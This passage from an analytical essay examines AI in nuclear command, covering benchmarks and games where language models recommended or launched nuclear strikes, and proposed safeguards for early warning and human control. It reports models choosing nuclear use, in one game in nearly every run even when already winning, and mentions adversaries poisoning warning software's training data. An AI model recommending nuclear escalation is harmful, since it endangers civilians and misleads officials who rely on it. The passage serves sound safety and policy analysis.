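*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a named country should do, which is closer to testing advice than Payne's simulations, in which models acted as leaders. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and Scale AI, an AI company that has worked on military decision software. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping other countries from acquiring them. Varying the countries and adding sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, which gave about 380,000 answers.

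In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional or nuclear force, or the use of either. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, every model answered no at least 99 per cent of the time.

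The models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. A model that picked its favourite option 85 per cent of the time would choose it five times in a row in only 44 per cent of cases (0.85⁵), so the low share doesn't mean that the models were choosing at random. More worryingly, for 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that another attempt might have given the opposite advice.

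This inconsistency also appears without multiple-choice questions. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had five earlier models answer in their own words, and all of them gave advice that varied in substance as well as wording.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the extra sentences did. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences aren't necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser would take them into account. When Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

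The extra sentences said that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. They raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the fixed options distorted the answers by adding "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. They mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, and only one of their 40 proposals had a nuclear element. In arms control, every model that rejected the options proposed conditional cooperation. Many of the refusals to cooperate may therefore have been given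 because the fixed options did not include conditional cooperation.

### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in both of these tests and in a third. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a simple board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons, the enemy couldn't retaliate and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions contained nothing about civilians or morality. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when it was already winning. In the benchmark it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers, and in Payne's tournament its rate of tactical nuclear use rose from 17 per cent without a deadline to 100 per cent with one. These figures count different things, but they clearly don't show a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons.

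Seemingly harmless wording can also have a large effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. The launch rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when the instruction was to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that the languages differ because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims. That is plausible, but five of the other models launched at high rates in every language.

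Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored how aggressive its actions were. They changed settings including temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
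|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| About 50 words of research on escalation added | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their evidence is too limited to support this conclusion, since they used one small model and ran ten games for each change they tested. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate will probably recommend de-escalation whether or not an attack is under way, which makes its advice less informative.

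Lowering the temperature mainly reduces random error, so a model that gives the same answer every time can still be biased. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Compared with people

People's answers also depend on framing. Smetana and colleagues showed American government employees an invented opinion poll, which shifted their answers by 23 percentage points, far more than the benchmark's extra sentences shifted any model's. Models' sensitivity to framing is therefore a weak reason on its own to prefer a human adviser, although the two tests changed different things and so don't show that models are less sensitive than people.

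Inconsistency is harder to compare between models and people, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to their scenarios. Experts who answered the same prompts five times, several weeks apart, might also disagree with themselves more than they expect. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that American students had in four geopolitical simulations, a design that could supply part of the comparison. The participants were students rather than officials, though, and assessing nuclear advice would still require human answers to nuclear scenarios.

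Officials bring different experience to a decision, so some of their mistakes may cancel out. Copies of a language model share the same training, so asking ten of them reduces the random differences between answers but not any bias they have in common. This difference probably matters more than the average level of error. If every department in a government used the same model, their agreement could look like independent confirmation, much as it did when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile.

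All the models tested are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, and newer models could be more or less cautious. The tests also leave out the official who receives the advice. Even a rare recommendation to strike could be dangerous if people tend to follow it, as Tao's participants often did. An official who distrusts the model may ignore it. Officials could also keep asking until the model gave the answer they wanted.

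## AI in nuclear command today and the safeguards proposed for it

The AI used in American nuclear command is much simpler than the language models in those tests, and it mainly helps with early warning. Several governments have promised that humans will keep control of the decision to launch, but they have promised much less about the AI systems that shape what a leader believes before deciding.

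### What the United States uses and is building

In February 2025, 30 officials and specialists met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command. They broadly agreed that it was already in use, mostly in early warning and signal processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). For example, the United States uses rule-based software to combine warning data from several command centres. Such software might classify an object as a missile only if it climbs faster than a certain speed.

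In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) notes that rule-based software is consistent, so others can replicate its decisions. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, may not give the same answer twice, and it is hard to find out why they gave a particular one. That would matter after a false alarm, because engineers usually have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. The workshop's participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning for nuclear command too, but they did not know whether it was considering language models.

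In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). If it works, crews will have fewer false missile tracks to examine.

The Pentagon sought a more ambitious AI system in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026. The system would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated process.

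The project description doesn't mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where operators have too few interceptors and must decide quickly how to use them. The case for automation is stronger there than in warning the president, although Patriot's record shows that automation can kill friendly pilots. But warning crews would also want a fast, combined picture of incoming missiles, and nothing in the description rules out giving it to them.

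Two successive commanders of US Strategic Command have discussed AI in general terms, but neither has said publicly which nuclear tasks it would take over. General Anthony Cotton, the commander in 2024, said that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise nuclear command and control, and that researchers must map the cascading risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, warned in August 2026 that AI might help adversaries to speed up cyberattacks and targeting, leaving less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll listed AI alongside the modernisation of nuclear command at the command's annual symposium.

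Experts disagree about how quickly AI is entering nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which gives higher priority to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command as one area where work continues. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality".

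Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts. Scharre and Depp describe AI inside nuclear operations, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative includes the intelligence, cyber and targeting work around them. An error in that work can still reach a president. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines how AI in non-nuclear command could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Old equipment slows the adoption of AI inside nuclear command itself. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said that much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI, which gives planners some time to decide where they want it.

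### What is known of Russia and China

Much less is public about Russia and China. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with two former American officials, discusses Perimetr, Russia's last-resort launch system. The podcast's summary argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. Perimetr is evidence that Russia is willing to automate, but it relies on fixed conditions and still needs people, so it is not evidence that Russia has given AI a part in the decision to launch.

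Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. The armed forces have also developed StarSee, a decision support system that combines intelligence for commanders. Neither is evidence that AI advises Chinese leaders on nuclear use. The early-warning system that China is now building would be an obvious place to use AI, since a new system has less old equipment to work around.

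Workshop participants warned that states uncertain about a rival's systems may assume the worst and believe that it has connected automatic launch to its warning sensors. A leader who believed this would have a reason to strike first in a crisis or to automate launch as well, even if the belief were false.

### What governments have promised

Section 1638 of the US defence act for the 2025 financial year sets a policy that AI must not weaken the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. The policy covers only the steps after that decision, so it does not limit the software used to assess a warning beforehand.

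In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. By 2025, all five major nuclear powers except Russia had made similar political statements. The UN General Assembly has also addressed AI in nuclear command in Resolution 80/23, which doesn't bind governments.

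At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also scheduled talks on AI for November. A working channel could be more useful than another statement of principle. When India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not told it promptly. But officers would have to be willing to use the channel and to admit a mistake to a rival while they are still finding out what happened.

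Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer aim from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control.

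Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because the governments have not published a text or defined "major". An order to start bomber engines, like the one Strategic Air Command gave on a false warning in June 1980, might not count as a major operation, though a rival could find it alarming.

Russia joined China and the United States in Shenzhen for a declaration on the same day. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and doesn't mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and President Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'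 from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue could cover AI, but the text doesn't commit the three governments to discussing it.

### A human decision on a machine's assessment

Suppose software combines the satellite and radar data, reports an attack with high confidence and drafts three possible strikes. The president hears a one-minute summary, picks a strike and reads out the code. A human has made the decision, so no government has broken its promise, but the belief that an attack is coming and the list of responses came from the software.

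The Nuclear Threat Initiative objects to relying on human control alone, arguing that nobody knows what meaningful control would be if leaders depended on AI-generated assessments, or if AI had sped events up so much that leaders needed it to keep pace. The Federation of American Scientists memo adds that control can erode without any change in the rules, since an officer whose job is to decide may come to defer to the machine and merely watch it.

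Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Liao also wants clear rules on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to rely on the machine. Such rules would be hard to verify, since an inspector could establish that a launch requires a person to turn a key, but not whether the officer who confirmed the warning had thought about it.

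A government could at least measure human control in its own forces by inserting wrong machine assessments into exercises and counting how often crews reject them. The careful operator in the earlier illustration and the one who mostly followed the screen would both satisfy a rule that a human must confirm the warning, but the careful operator would reject more of the wrong assessments.

### What AI could improve

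False alarms are the most promising target. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In the earlier peacetime example, software that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and kept every real one would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Ten of every eleven alarms would still be false, and a crew that had heard how good the new software was might forget this.

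AI could also monitor the equipment. A program that checks sensor readings for odd patterns might detect a failing part before it produced a false warning. In June 1980 officers needed a few minutes to notice that the false numbers made no sense, and software could have flagged them sooner. This use is more practical than judging attacks because equipment does fail, so engineers can collect real examples to learn from. It would do harm mainly if crews treated the lack of an alert as proof that a warning was sound, as officials say some staff did with targeting software before the strike on the school in Minab.

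Faster analysis might give leaders more time, which Messmer considers the main potential benefit, but the gain is easy to overestimate. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect the launch at minute 1 and crews report their confidence at minute 4. Software that did the crews' work instantly would save three minutes, so the president might have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Reaching the president and the advisers takes the next five minutes, and faster analysis would not shorten that step.

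Some workshop participants hoped that AI would offset human bias by presenting a more balanced analysis. On the cruiser USS Vincennes, a program that compared the crew's spoken reports with the altitude data could have shown that the report of a descending plane was false. But that check needs only subtraction, and the case for small, reliable checks like it is stronger than the case for a system that produces its own assessment of the situation.

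### What AI could make worse

Agahi accepts that AI may be good at detecting launches but doubts that it can tell whether a launch is a threat, because that depends on politics and military context. For example, a perfect classifier would have correctly identified the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 as a real rocket, but the Russian crews would still have needed to know why it had been launched.

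Training data is a harder problem. Messmer points out that few data from nuclear crises exist, so a system trained on other crises might misread the signals in a nuclear one. Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, and the Defense Innovation Unit counts it as an advantage if a bidder can generate or use synthetic data. But simulated attacks are built on their designers' assumptions about what an attack would look like. The false warning of November 1979 came from a simulation of a mass Soviet attack, and a classifier trained on similar simulations might have been very confident that the attack was real.

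An enemy could also interfere with the software by poisoning its training data or later feeding it inputs designed to mislead it, according to the Federation of American Scientists memo. Older computers have weaknesses too, but engineers can read through their rules to look for one that has been changed. Large models are harder to inspect. A system's failure also does more harm when a crew depends on it more heavily. Workshop participants feared that people's skills would decay and that a breakdown would then cause panic.

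Language models that write scenarios could also distort officials' judgement of nuclear risk. Planners might use one to explore how a crisis over Taiwan could develop. If 5 of its 20 scenarios end in nuclear use, an official may conclude that the risk is about 25 per cent. That figure would not measure the risk, because the model wrote the scenarios to be plausible and varied rather than drawing them at random from possible futures. Seeing nuclear use so often could still make it seem normal, and planners might build the scenarios into war plans as assumptions.

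The effect could spread to the other side. An official who has read many scenarios in which missile crews disperse before a strike will find a real dispersal more frightening. If that official's government raises its alert, its rival may see this as a sign of attack and raise its own, giving both governments real evidence of danger. The KGB's search for signs of a first strike worked in a similar way, because headquarters' fears shaped the reports it received.

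This argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that reading AI-generated scenarios changes officials' estimates of nuclear risk, or that the change would last. The models' tendency to escalate in simulated crises makes one-sided scenarios more likely, though that tendency depended heavily on the instructions. The same tool could also write ten innocent explanations for a troop movement, which Jervis might have welcomed. Researchers could test this by giving officials escalatory scenarios, innocent ones or none, and then asking them to put a probability on an ambiguous event.

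These arguments support using AI for narrow tasks that have real data and answers people can check. The workshop largely agreed, but it classed early warning as a low-stakes use, while the Federation of American Scientists memo classed it as high-stakes. The workshop was referring to existing rule-based software. Even so, the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support the memo's classification, since they began with ordinary computers and a faulty chip.

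### Before the software goes into service

The workshop found no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a standard risk assessment that would test software together with its operators, in conditions close to real use, "for example when operators are tired, distracted, or under pressure". The tests would also include simulated attacks on the software.

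The false alarm of 3 June 1980 is a good reason to include procedures in testing as well. Officers judged correctly that there was no attack, but the conference one of them called to tell others led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. Testing the chip, the officers or the checklist separately would not have revealed this problem, because it arose from how they worked together. Patriot crews also repeated their mistakes in tests whenever events departed from the script. These are case histories rather than trials, but they all support the same conclusion.

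Joint testing could fail for several reasons. Organisers may write exercises that their crews can pass. Test data may leak onto live screens, as it did in 1979 and 1980. Results may also become outdated quickly, because the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders who can keep retraining their models in service. The version a crew used in March might not be the version testers approved in January. A warning system would need a frozen version and a new test after every update, which would lose some of the benefit of rapid improvement.

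Calibration training has the best experimental support of any safeguard here, because Friedman tested a short version on officials in a randomised experiment. But the gain was modest, and nobody knows whether it lasts even a week. Training could also make crews so sceptical of warnings that they doubt a real one.

Teaching people about AI needs similar care, because Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about it relied on it most. Letting crews see their own system fail may work better. One bad failure seemed to protect Tao's participants from a later false warning, though they may just have started ignoring the machine. Exercises should therefore include cases in which the AI is right and the crew's first impression is wrong.

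The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends that every nuclear-armed state hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent and comprehensive checks of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It wants these reviews to cover AI. It also says that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear officials don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expertise.

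Historical evidence moderately supports this proposal. Inquiries after the American false alarms found faults and led to repairs at NORAD, but those alarms had already become public. Sagan found that organisations left to themselves often hid near misses or failed to learn from them, which is a good argument for independence.

An independent review can still miss the problem if it covers only nuclear command, because reviewers won't examine an intelligence office where an analyst uses a language model to draft a report that later reaches the president. Reviewers also visit only occasionally, while the software keeps changing. The memo proposes seating two of the Pentagon's technology bodies on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the American arsenal. This would provide steadier attention, but those bodies also develop or promote military AI, so they could not replace outside reviewers.

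### While crews assess a warning

At least one source of warning should reach the crew without passing through AI. This extends the two-sensor rule to the software that interprets the sensors' data, because a second sensor adds little if one program processes both and makes the same mistake with each.

The figures below assume that both of the earlier illustrative sensors have given the alarm in peacetime, when 1 event in 100,000 is an attack. Each sensor has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The figures differ only in how many of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a flaw in shared software.

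| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Even if only one false alarm in a hundred has a common cause, the second sensor loses about half its value. A designer who reduced each sensor's errors but processed both sensors' data with the same model could therefore leave the crew worse off.

The historical evidence for separate channels is strong. In 1979 and 1980 officers exposed the false warnings by checking data that had not come through NORAD's faulty equipment. In Iraq, two Patriot batteries that shared a weakness confirmed each other's false missile. Separate channels would not help with a real rocket, which would appear on all of them. Routine could also weaken the safeguard. If the AI's display is quicker and clearer, crews may stop looking at the plain display, and budget officials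 may later question why the Air Force maintains it. To keep crews in the habit of checking it, they would need exercises in which only the plain display is right.

A second proposal is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They might enter a probability of attack and one reason for it. Supervisors could then see whether the AI had changed anyone's mind. If the AI's judgement matched the officer's recorded one, they would at least know that the officer had reached it without the AI.

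The evidence that answering before receiving advice helps people resist wrong advice is indirect. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, all participants answered first, and some still switched to a wrong answer after receiving advice, so answering first doesn't always prevent this error. No group received the advice first, so the study can't show whether answering first helped. Researchers could easily test this by varying the order.

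The rule could fail if officers typed in a careless figure to get to the next screen. It could also make them stubborn, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. The first judgement is independent only if the officer forms it from data that the AI has not sorted. A commander should also see the record of disagreement. If the system passes on only the final answer, a president will hear that the crew's answer matches the AI's, but not that the crew changed its answer after seeing the AI's.

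Displaying a system's uncertainty seems the simplest safeguard, and the Defense Innovation Unit already asks for confidence scores, but these scores can mislead when attacks are much rarer in reality than in the training data. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events. A score of "99 per cent", though correct for the training data, then means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce the data received. If only 1 real event in 100,000 is an attack, the true chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent, roughly a thousandth of what the operators see on the display.

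A better display would show what the sensors detected separately from the assumed frequency of attacks. It would also show whether the figure is the chance of a missile or of an attack, and give the most likely innocent explanation. Friedman's results are only weak evidence for using numbers instead of words, since officials were overconfident with both.

Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to different confidence levels in a nuclear warning. In the final crisis of Tao's study, the AI's stated confidence left a one-in-three chance of no launch, yet many of the participants who had seen only a reliable AI still struck first. Showing this uncertainty may not restrain people if it appears beside a recommendation to strike.

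### When the leader chooses

The option menu could list "do not launch" alongside the strikes and describe its consequences just as fully. The briefer would say which forces would survive, including the submarines, and how long the president could wait before ordering retaliation. In Weiner's experiment, more people declined to launch when the list included that choice. The result is unpublished and no figures are public, but Slovic and colleagues also found that the options offered changed people's choices, so the direction of the effect is believable. Since the change would be very easy to make, it doesn't need very strong evidence.

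A president might still pass over the option not to launch if the head of Strategic Command read it out last and in a discouraging tone. Software that drafts the menu could also omit the option or describe it as surrender, so people should write that entry in advance and the software should be unable to edit it. Every rival already knows that a president can refuse to launch, so hearing about the option should not make a rival doubt American resolve, as some defenders of deterrence may worry it would.

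More time would help with nearly everything else on this list, because crews could compare channels, officers could disagree, and advisers could join the call. In 1979 the conference took almost six minutes to declare the warning false, about as long as a president might have for the whole decision. Experiments on deadlines give weaker support, because most used mild pressure and ordinary tasks, and nobody has published a comparison of launch decisions under different time limits.

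AI is only one way to get that time. Workshop participants pointed out that changes in doctrine might achieve as much with less risk, and the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing such alternatives before anyone installs AI. Instant analysis would add about three minutes to Blair's timeline, while giving up launch on warning would remove the deadline. However, a real attack might then destroy missiles in their silos before they could fire. The United States could accept that risk more easily than a state with few submarines at sea.

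Faster AI analysis may not give leaders more time to decide. Workshop participants feared that it would encourage faster decisions, so that minutes saved in the warning centre would shorten the whole process instead of lengthening the president's part of it. AI advice can also slow decisions. In a wargame on a Taiwan crisis that the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, hosted in 2024, leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Such a delay may be valuable in a crisis that lasts for weeks, but a president who stopped to question the software during a seven-minute conference would have less time to question the head of Strategic Command.
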